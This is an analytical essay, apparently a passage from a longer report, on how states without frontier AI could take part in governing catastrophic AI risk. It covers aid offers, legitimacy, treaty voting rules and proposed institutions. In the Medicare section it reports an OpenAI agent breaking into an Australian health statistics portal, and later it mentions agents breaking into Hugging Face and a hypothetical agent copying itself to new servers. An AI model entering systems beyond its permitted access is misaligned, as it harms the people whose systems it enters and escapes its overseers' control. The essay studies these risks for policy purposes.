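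The country that houses the chips would also gain power over its neighbours, which is a reason for joint management. Velasco and colleagues also propose limiting any one supplier to 25% of the equipment and publishing how much of the capacity people use. They warn that most poorer countries need more reliable electricity before they can run large computing sites.

### American and Chinese offers

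Governments waiting for a global fund can already accept help from the United States or China. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. An earlier American partnership pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. Companies invest far more, including $1.7 billion by Microsoft in Indonesia, but they expect to earn it back. OpenAI's offers to partner governments include nationwide chatbot access in the United Arab Emirates.

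China's main attraction is its open-weight models, which a government can keep running even if relations with Beijing deteriorate. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang also promised a fund within five years for a "Digital South" initiative and invited countries to join China's new AI cooperation organisation (MLex's *Chinese premier calls for global AI cooperation, pledges digital fund* (2025)). A Global AI Capacity Development Network held discussions in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026).

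Of the two offers, the American hosted model is easier to contain, but the events of June showed how quickly a foreign user can lose access to it. The Chinese open-weight model is more dependable. A country can reduce its dependence on the American service by keeping the Chinese model as a backup, unless the American company demands exclusivity.

Neither the United States nor China offers benefits mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Dennis and colleagues expect the United States to use benefits to win support for its own approach to AI, including keeping technology from its adversaries. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). While that remains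 American policy, it is hard to imagine a worldwide agreement in which states receive benefits for accepting safety duties. Competition between the two countries could also weaken any safety conditions, because a government that dislikes Washington's terms can ask Beijing for easier ones.

Development institutions are making smaller offers. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). Projects like this may do more for growth than for safety, but they reduce the pressure on poor countries to choose a patron.

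### Whether anyone could price a forgone frontier programme

The ozone fund paid a factory's incremental cost, meaning the extra cost of complying, which an accountant could work out from equipment prices and electricity bills. A similar fund for AI could pay for an inspectorate, whose incremental cost an accountant could also work out. If a treaty banned a dangerous open-weight model, the AI fund could also pay a health ministry the difference between the cost of running that model itself and the cost of renting a safer one. If the ministry's bill rose from $200,000 to $500,000 a year, the incremental cost would be $300,000 a year.

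Giving up a national frontier AI programme differs from closing a CFC factory because the loss is strategic. The country might forgo an industry, a military advantage or the ability to resist foreign pressure, and nobody knows how large those losses would be. They would also continue indefinitely. A factory owner destroys the old equipment, but a country that cancels an AI programme keeps its engineers and can start again, so it could keep asking for payment.

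Suppose that a country's frontier programme costs $10 billion, and that success would be worth $5 trillion to the country but would expose other countries to an expected loss of $1 trillion from a possible catastrophe. If q is the chance of success, giving up the programme costs the country q × $5 trillion − $10 billion, and other countries gain q × $1 trillion.

| Chance of reaching the frontier | Country's loss from giving up | Gain to other countries | Result |
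|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $90 billion | $20 billion | No payment would satisfy both sides |
| 0.22% | $1 billion | $2.2 billion | A deal is possible |
| 0.01% | −$9.5 billion | $0.1 billion | The country does better to give up unpaid |

With these numbers, a payment can work only if the chance of success is between 0.2% and 0.25%. If the chance is lower, the programme isn't worth its cost to the country, and if it is higher, the country will want more than its restraint is worth to others. This range depends on the invented figures. If success would expose other countries to an expected loss of more than $5 trillion, they could afford to pay whatever the chance of success. But the price depends on what the country's government believes that chance to be, and a government that overrates its engineers will ask for too much.

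Most states without frontier AI belong in the bottom row. Velasco and colleagues say that the challenge for low- and lower-middle-income countries is how to spend scarce resources, and that competing at the frontier is not a serious option. They point out that adapting an existing model is getting cheaper while training a frontier model is getting more expensive. The UN's scientific panel finds that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that specialised tools have already helped in health and agriculture. Kenya would therefore lose very little by promising not to train a frontier model, if it could still adapt and use models trained by others.

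The reply is much weaker for India, South Korea or a group of countries that pool their resources. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, because they consider depending on foreign models as bad as falling behind. New techniques let data centres in several countries work on one training run, though nobody has yet shown that the most promising techniques work at the scale of the largest models. Europe has only about a tenth of the AI compute of the United States, so success is far from certain. But governments that start such a project because they distrust foreign suppliers are unlikely to abandon it in return for hosted access. They would have more reason to accept limits that also applied to the United States and China.

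## Whose consent rules on catastrophic AI risk require

A payment might persuade Malaysia to inspect its data centres even if it had no part in deciding what the inspectors look for. Its government could still question the legitimacy of the rule by asking what right anyone had to write it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A competent and honest AI agency might have the right to rule even if most Nigerians regarded it as a Western club and didn't accept its authority. An agency that hid accidents might lack that right, even if it was popular and most people believed it had it.

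An institution can earn legitimacy by deciding fairly, which political scientists call input legitimacy, or by getting good results, which they call output legitimacy. A vote by all UN members on a training limit would be fair, but the result would be terrible if the vote finished two years too late. If the United States and China secretly agreed to stop a dangerous project, the result would be good, but nobody else would have had a say. Results matter a great deal when the danger is a catastrophe, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that an agency prevented, so people will have to judge an AI agency largely by its procedures.

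### Two standards from political theory

Buchanan and Keohane think it is a mistake to support only fully just institutions. Governments disagree about what justice requires, and the world needs working institutions to make progress towards it. They also reject three simpler tests: the consent of states, the consent of democratic states alone, and the kind of democracy people now expect within a country.

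Their own standard has several parts, which Karlsson Schaffer (2010) summarises and then criticises in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. The institution must meet basic moral conditions, such as not violating human rights, and must give outsiders the information they need to judge and challenge it. An AI agency that kept every developer's test results secret would fail this last condition, no matter how many governments had signed its charter.

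The other standard is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with a novel in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms, but foreigners have no democratic way to object, and one country sends soldiers. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he also saw that it could give foreigners a vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections.

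### The Medicare breach

Australians have already experienced a mild case of a risk they had no part in accepting. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

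OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. It emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws. Officials noticed the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

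The breach did little direct harm. The portal held aggregate statistics and no personal records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). But officials were not sure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken far too long, and he raised the breach in a speech at the UN. Australia received no earlier warning even though it is a close American ally, has its own AI safety institute and signed the Bletchley Declaration.

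### The argument for a say

The moral case for including states without frontier AI can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers of frontier AI expose people in other countries to a serious risk.
2. Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk must be able to justify it to them.
3. The governments of those people are the representatives available to hear the justification and answer it.
4. So those governments are owed a say in the rules.

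Each step can be disputed. Even if all the steps hold, the conclusion does not follow, because a right to a justification is weaker than a right to help decide.

### Risks that come with benefits

The Medicare agent shows that an AI system can break into another country's computers without anyone intending it, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether people should get a say only if a decision actually affects their interests, or whether a probable or possible effect is enough. If only actual effects counted, people would gain a say over a catastrophe only after it had happened, when it would be useless. A substantial chance of serious harm therefore has to count.

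Developers can reply that they also bring benefits and may reduce the risk. A model that finds flaws in hospital software lets the hospital repair them, and a careful company at the frontier may keep a reckless one from getting there first. Such benefits could outweigh the danger, but the people exposed to it may weigh the two differently. Suppose a model is worth $300 a year to the average Barbadian and carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing them. Someone who would pay $200 a year to avoid that chance is better off with the model, while someone who would pay $500 is worse off. OpenAI cannot know which is true of most Barbadians without asking them, and it profits from assuming they are better off.

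### Protection, compensation or a vote

People who live downstream of a chemical plant have a right to clean water, and to damages if the plant poisons it, but they don't usually get a vote on the plant's board. Australians might likewise be owed protection from OpenAI's agents, and compensation when that protection fails, but no say in what OpenAI trains. Some contributors to Fung and Gray's volume take a similar view, and think many apparent failures to consult people are actually violations of their basic rights.

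This objection works well for the Medicare breach, because OpenAI could pay for the repairs and the investigation. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because no company could compensate a country for millions of deaths, and there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation. If people can't be compensated afterwards, they have a stronger claim to influence the decision beforehand.

Besides a vote, Fung and Gray count as influence the right to speak in a council and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. The philosopher Robert Goodin goes much further and would give everyone a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but argues that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of determining who should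 decide what. It also questions whether people with unequal interests in a decision should have equal rights over it.

A narrower rule gives a say only to those who must obey a law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this rule and conclude that the all-affected principle has to supplement it. The distinction between being bound and being affected is still useful for AI. Either principle would require Kenya's consent to a treaty that obliged it to ban certain training runs. An American rule on how OpenAI tests its agents affects Kenyans without binding them. Their claim to a say is therefore weaker, and a right to object and receive a reasoned answer might satisfy it.

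If each state had one vote, a Barbadian would have about 5,000 times the influence of an Indian, although a global catastrophe would threaten both equally. The economic stakes are also uneven, since an AI limit would cost California far more than Malawi. Lefkowitz (2016) points out in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view implies a law is illegitimate if states with unequal stakes make it by equal votes. Treaties partly avoid this problem because a state can decline to join, but declining would not protect Barbados from the risks of an American AI model.

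### Whether governments speak for their people

Buchanan and Keohane reject simple state consent because many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. Bahrain signed the Call for Control, for example, but its king appoints the government, so the signature is weak evidence of what Bahrainis want. Counting only democracies would leave out the people of Bahrain altogether. It would also leave out China, without which no agreement on frontier AI would work.

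There are two reasons to want a government's agreement to an AI treaty. China's agreement matters because its officials can stop a Chinese developer. A democracy's agreement also carries some of its voters' authority. A treaty could need the first kind of agreement to be effective and the second to have a good claim to be obeyed.

Elected governments may also represent their people poorly on AI, but voters and parliaments can press them to do better. The Australian emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them, and they embarrassed both the government and OpenAI. A representative to an AI agency who reported to a parliament would face similar pressure. In a country without a free parliament, unelected outside researchers and civil society groups could at least put objections on the record.

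### Whether states are the right parties

Companies make many of the most important decisions. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that a handful of them decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Australia could therefore win a seat on an international body and still have no influence over an agent that OpenAI is testing internally.

The same essay says that states keep formidable powers over companies. In June, for example, an American order took two Anthropic models offline. States also still dominate international negotiations on AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that companies and civil society take part, but that governments make the decisive choices when they set agendas, negotiate texts and carry them out. A state without frontier AI can therefore influence a company by negotiating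 with the government that has authority over it, provided that government agrees to act. The United States could, for instance, require developers to notify a foreign government within 72 hours of discovering that an AI agent had entered that government's systems. OpenAI has introduced its own framework for disclosing such incidents, but the framework is voluntary and the company can change it at any time.

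On this argument, Australia and Barbados therefore have a good claim to be warned promptly, to receive a reasoned answer when they object, and to refuse rules that would bind them. They also have some claim to help decide which risks are too great for any company to take, since no later payment could make up for a catastrophe. The argument does not support giving every state an equal vote on every decision.

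### Whether governments obey unfair rules less

Someone who rejects the moral argument may still want to include these states because their cooperation is useful. Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons can outlast support based on self-interest, because interests change and threats become less effective. A government that resents a rule can undermine it without openly breaking it. Malaysia, for example, could send inspectors to a data centre twice a year to count the chips but never have them ask who rents them.

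Experiments give this idea some support. In a study published in 2011, Alessandro Tavoni and three colleagues had 240 students play a game modelled on climate negotiations. Each group of six had to put €120 into a common account over ten rounds. If the group fell short, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose the money they had kept. Half of the groups succeeded when players had equal funds, but only two in ten did when some players had already paid in heavily and others nothing. When players could announce how much they planned to give, seven in ten equal groups and six in ten unequal ones succeeded. There were only ten groups of each kind, so chance could explain some of these differences. The study also measured willingness to contribute, which is not quite the same as willingness to obey a rule.

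An experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, published in 2010, isolated the effect of choosing a rule. Students voted on whether to penalise players who exploited a partner's cooperation, and a computer decided at random whether to respect the vote or impose its own choice. Students cooperated more under the penalty when their vote had produced it than when the computer had imposed it. This held even among students who had voted the same way, so the difference did not arise only because cooperative people chose the penalty.

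In 2012, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. People preferred agreements that included more countries and shared costs according to familiar ideas of fairness, but they also preferred cheaper ones. Their answers show which agreements voters might support, but a government can still ignore a popular treaty after signing it.

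The records of real treaties are harder to interpret. Governments tend to join treaties they already expect to meet, so high compliance may only mean that a treaty requires little. Treaties that give poor countries votes may also give them money, as the ozone treaty does, and the money rather than the votes could explain the compliance. Ackerman (2009), in *Financing for Climate Investments*, attributes that treaty's success to its equal treatment of rich and developing countries, but also to its payments, its handling of trade and its threshold for stricter duties.

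Perceived unfairness can also drive away a powerful state, as the US Senate's objections to Kyoto showed. An AI treaty that most developing countries considered fair would still fail to control American developers if the United States considered it unfair and stayed out. The practical case for seeking a state's consent is strongest for states that have something to inspect or withhold, such as Malaysia and the Netherlands. It is much weaker for Malawi, whose disobedience would hardly change the risk, so Malawi's claim to a say rests mainly on the moral argument.

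### How the ozone treaty counts votes

The committee that runs the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund has 14 members, seven from developing countries and seven from richer ones. They try to reach consensus. If they fail, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group.

When all 14 members vote, a two-thirds majority is ten votes. A proposal backed by seven richer members and three developing ones would still fail, because three is not a majority of the seven developing members. One backed by six richer members and four developing ones would pass. No member can block a decision alone, but any four from the same group can. So neither the donors nor the countries that receive the money can decide how to spend it without support from most of the other group.

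The treaty's full membership uses a similar rule to tighten the timetable for chemicals the treaty already controls. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of all consumption, which gave the heaviest users of CFCs a veto. In London in 1990, members agreed to replace the consumption test with a majority in each group. A tighter timetable binds even members that voted against it, but the addition of a new chemical applies only in countries that ratify the change.

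Copying this rule for AI would require deciding which states belong in which group. If one group consisted of the states with frontier AI, its only members would be the United States and China, and a majority would require both. Each would therefore have a veto, while the other states would need about 65 votes, just over a third of the total, to block a decision.

| Rule | Who can block a decision |
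|---|---|
| Consensus | Any one state |
| Ozone rule, with rich and developing groups | More than a third of all voters, or half of either group |
| Ozone rule, with frontier and non-frontier groups | The United States, China, or more than a third of all voters |

The two vetoes might not matter much, since nobody could enforce a frontier rule against either country anyway. Grouping countries by income instead would probably put China with the developing countries, which could then outvote it. China would have little reason to accept being outvoted on decisions about its own laboratories.

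### Consensus and the failure in Antalya

The members of the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus, which means a proposal passes if nobody formally objects. This gives the Marshall Islands, with about 40,000 people, the same power as China to block a text. It also lets a handful of governments prevent the adoption of a text that countries have negotiated for years, as Sarfraz (2026) complains in *How consensus became a veto on climate action*.

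Both effects were visible at COP31, the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, where governments failed to adopt an overarching agreement. Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, who led the negotiations, later said that Saudi Arabia had insisted that any mention of fossil fuels "must be out", according to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #7* (2026). The draft omitted fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama and several island states then refused to endorse it. AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) reports that a late, veiled reference to phasing out fossil fuels was too weak to save the deal.

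Governments disagree about who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung hold the EU responsible and report that it threatened to walk out, but either side could block what the other wanted. Saudi Arabia would not accept a text that named fossil fuels, and the EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands insisted on one that did. Because a decision required consensus, governments made none on that issue, though they still adopted separate decisions on adaptation, technology and finance.

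A vote might not have helped the island states. The convention already allows a three-quarters majority, about 149 of its 198 members, to amend its text. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) names Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize, the EU, Britain and Norway as objectors to the final text. Counting all 27 EU members, that makes 33 states, but blocking a three-quarters majority would have taken 50. Unless 17 more had objected, a vote could have adopted the text that the Marshall Islands called a threat to its future.

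It is also unclear whether a stronger text would have passed. Chatterjee and Kung, relying on unnamed sources for their account of the private talks, report that the EU claimed 130 countries supported a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, while groups totalling more than 100 countries did not. The two figures cannot both be right, because fewer than 200 countries took part. Even 130 votes would have fallen short of three-quarters.

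Governments set aside a long-standing proposal by Papua New Guinea and Mexico to allow voting on the summit's opening day, according to Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung say governments also failed to agree on a separate item about how the convention makes decisions and left it for the next summit. Anka Haber's *COP31’in ardından BM iklim zirvelerinde reform çağrısı* (2026) reports that Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, saw room for some reform, while former US vice president Al Gore wanted a comprehensive overhaul. The UN climate body announced reforms on 4 December, according to Reuters' *UN Climate Body Unveils Reforms After COP31 Talks Collapse* (2026).

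### Deciding in an emergency

No voting rule could have stopped the Medicare agent, which got into the portal before anyone in Canberra was at work. Other emergencies might last for days, for example if a thief offered a model's weights for sale or an agent kept copying itself to new servers. Consensus would be a poor rule for these cases because one government could delay the response, perhaps to protect its own company. The ozone rule is better, but delegates would still have to meet, study the evidence and consult their governments.

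One solution is to let an action go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a short-notice inspection of another member. The inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. This makes it hard for the accused government's allies to block an inspection, although governments have avoided using the procedure.

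An AI agreement could give a small panel, drawn equally from states with and without frontier AI, the power to order a 14-day pause. The pause would end unless the full membership renewed it under the ozone rule. A rival might call for a pause to hold back a competitor, so the panel should have to publish its reasons soon after ordering one. It should also need more votes to switch off a model that hospitals are using than to interrupt a training run, because a mistaken shutdown could cause deaths.

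Governments would consent to this procedure in advance and would then have to follow orders they had not individually approved. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to joining a club, whose members have a reason to follow its rules even when they think a particular rule is unwise. But the panel's order would constrain a developer only if the developer's own government enforced it. If the United States had not agreed to enforce such orders, even a unanimous panel could do little about an American developer beyond warning everyone else.

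### How to tell a real say from a token one

A state can attend every meeting without influencing the outcome. In Antalya, every developing country could formally block the agreement. But according to Chatterjee and Kung, several of their negotiating groups had not been consulted for days before the final text appeared in the early hours of 22 November. The closing session began that afternoon. A veto is useful, but it only lets a government reject what others have written, and a small delegation that receives a long document hours before the closing session may not know whether to block it.

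How early governments see a draft is therefore a good sign of how much their views count, and so is their access to evidence. If American and Chinese officials can read a developer's full test results while Kenya's representative gets a two-page summary, Kenya cannot judge whether a proposed limit is too loose. The full results would be of little use if Kenya had nobody who could interpret them, so a real say may also require money for staff.

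The final text of the rules can also help show whether a government's views were considered. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's AI strategy lists environmental damage and harm to African values among its main categories of risk. If African governments helped to write global rules and none of these concerns appeared in them, there would be reason to suspect that those governments had been ignored, but not proof, because a government can lose an argument fairly. If the body writing the rules had to answer objections in writing, it would be easier to tell whether a government had been ignored or had lost fairly, and the body's record over many decisions would show whether the same states always lost.

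Notification is easier to measure than influence over a text. Australia was welcome at AI safety summits, but it learned about the Medicare breach through an inbox for tips from the public. A government with a real say would have an agreed contact and a deadline for notification, and after each incident it could check whether the developer had met that deadline.

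## Which institutions would give these states a part, and what they would do in them

Some institution has to set the deadline for reporting an AI incident to a foreign government and keep the list of contacts. Five arrangements could do this and other work, but only one of them, the UN process, is already running.

| Arrangement | What states without frontier AI would do | Do the United States and China have to agree? | Likeliest failure |
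|---|---|---|---|
| UN process | Nominate scientists, debate, help write voluntary standards | No, but nothing binds them unless they do | Talk without results |
| China's AI organisation | Vote, train staff, align technical standards | China has signed and the United States has not | Few states ratify, or China steers it |
| Middle-power coalition | Set joint conditions for selling AI, or build a frontier model | No, though most of the chips are American | Too little money, or no chips |
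| US–China deal | Join later and apply the terms at home | Yes | The two never agree |
| Treaty to halt dangerous development | Ban large training runs, declare chips, admit inspectors | Yes | No agreement, or a secret project |

### The UN process

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years (South Centre, 2026). Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the Panel's mandate as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Brookings reports that when the Panel presented the report in July 2026, its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

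The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was still blunt about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The press release for its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Malawi could not produce such an analysis itself and gets it free. But the Panel's job is to synthesise existing research, so it depends on what developers choose to reveal.

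The Panel could also lose its authority. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, warns that such scientific bodies decline when they stop balancing scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, perhaps an earlier count. The co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a non-binding summary of the discussion, which says developing countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as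 well as access to it. In the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that governments start with technical basics. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested a minimum level of compatibility by 2027, which Chatham House thinks could include shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages.

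At the Bridgetown summit in November, António Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI risk management framework. According to allAfrica, it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot apply these measures alone. Kenya could adopt a testing standard on its own, but independent oversight of an American model would require American cooperation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

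Taking part requires little more than travel and officials' time, partly because the process involves so few demands. The United States still voted against the Panel's membership in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and economic growth, and the White House science adviser rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September. UN standards could still spread among the countries that buy AI, but Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

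### China's AI organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members in August: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but not India, Nigeria or Singapore. By November there were 38 members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

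States could join without choosing China over the West. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed the Call for Control, and Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO's functions include matching countries that want AI with suppliers, training people, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and supporting open-source development. It covers only civilian AI. One of its purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but none of the functions he lists is to test frontier models or restrain their developers.

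Every member sits on the Council, which tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 members voted, 26 votes would pass a decision and 13 could block it, so China has no formal veto.

WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin work. China was the first state to ratify, in November 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). If it began with three members, two could hold a meeting and make decisions together. (Magliveras says one vote would be enough, but one vote out of two falls short of two-thirds.)

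WAICO members would pay dues based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the poorest countries. The Council may also accept money from companies and other outsiders, as long as this does not distort its work. A member can leave with a year's notice. SESEC asks whether WAICO will allow real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards, and the answer may matter more to Kenya than the dues.

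WAICO would give Kenya a vote equal to that of a frontier state. But China seems very unlikely to let the members vote on what DeepSeek may train, and it could leave if they tried. WAICO also has no authority over American developers, who build many of the most capable models.

### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers could agree on common conditions for selling AI in their countries. Chatham House suggests that small coalitions write shared standards, such as standards for detecting deepfakes, that other governments could then adopt. Existing national regulators would do most of the work. Leicht doubts that American developers would accept conditions that seriously burdened them.

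*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) proposes that these countries build frontier models together. It calls them "bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. A joint project would spare them the choice between depending on foreign models and falling behind.

Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Ten countries could split the cost of one cluster at about $2 billion each. But these figures cover a single run and a single cluster, and leading developers may need several a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their figures are unreliable, and note that Anthropic's chief executive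 expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026.

The European Union plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That would be a large increase. In October 2025, the clusters Epoch AI had recorded in G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of only 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Abecassis and colleagues also say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The project could invite these researchers, but they include people born in France who have spent their careers in California, so it is unclear how many would join.

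Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff. Most of the work would take place at a few central sites, under managers who could act without waiting for every government to agree. Less committed countries could join as research partners, a role that might suit Barbados. Malawi would probably get nothing unless the members shared their models.

The United States would not have to join the project, but it could obstruct it by refusing export licences for chips. Abecassis and colleagues concede that in practice the project's computing power would come from American chips.

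The project might also increase catastrophic risk by adding another frontier developer. In the earlier example, where three developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a fourth with the same chance would raise the total risk from 14.3% to 18.5%. Abecassis and colleagues expect their project to be more careful and to push rivals to compete on safety, since many researchers would prefer to work for a responsible developer. They also think a working model would give members more influence over global rules. But members would gain that influence only after spending billions, and they would then have a reason to oppose rules that restrict their own model.

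Using open-weight models is much cheaper than building new ones. The blueprint puts their lag behind the frontier at more than six months in one passage and three months in another, and the three-month figure is closer to the gap at the end of 2026. Its better argument for building is that governments may stop companies from releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough.

### A deal between the United States and China

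The United States and China could agree on limits first and let other states join later. The two governments discussed AI in 2026, but by early December neither had published a commitment to limit frontier development. Presidents Biden and Xi made a much narrower commitment in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A pact between the United States and China would still need other countries fairly soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why both countries would want South Korea and India to join.

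Other countries that joined a deal between the two leading AI powers would apply its limits at home, inspect data centres and help stop chip smuggling. They would have had no part in drafting these duties, and the deal might do more to protect the two powers' lead than to prevent a catastrophe. India has stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason. The deal could also collapse if either power suspected the other of running a secret project.

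### A treaty to halt the most dangerous development

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted such a deal as a full treaty (2025). It would stop work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Countries could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers know how to make more advanced systems safe, which might take decades.

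Several of the duties would apply to a state with no frontier developer.

| What triggers the duty | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Forbid it |
| Someone wants to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ calculations | Forbid it |
| Someone wants to train a model with more than 10²² calculations, but within those limits | Report the code and data first, and let American and Chinese inspectors on site approve or refuse |
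| A group of connected AI chips is more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Put it in a declared site within 120 days, open the site to inspectors, and update the register every 90 days |
| Someone plans to move AI chips | Give 14 days' notice and wait for approval |
| A factory makes AI chips | Allow monitoring, or stop production |

The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, including research on better training methods. States would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable action against development in countries outside the treaty.

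The ban on large training runs would have little effect on Barbados, because nobody there conducts them, but the limits on chips would affect even modest projects. According to the draft, 16 chips as powerful as an H100 would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. If Caribbean governments bought a shared pool of 1,000 such chips, it would reach the first total in under three hours and the second in about 12 days. The pool could not build a frontier model by today's standards, but any training job longer than three hours would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

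Under the draft treaty, Malawi would have to look for clusters of 17 or more chips, although the draft says finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. International inspectors would help, but Malawi would still need customs officers and police who knew what to look for. The Netherlands would give up more, because ASML could not sell chip-making machines, even to another member, without the joint approval of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China.

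The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto proposals from the technical staff. It may invite other states to its debates and could later add members. Only Council members fund the regular budget, so Kenya would pay no dues if it joined, but it would also have no vote. If Kenya stayed out, the treaty's members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips and might impose economic sanctions, so its consent to join would carry little moral weight.

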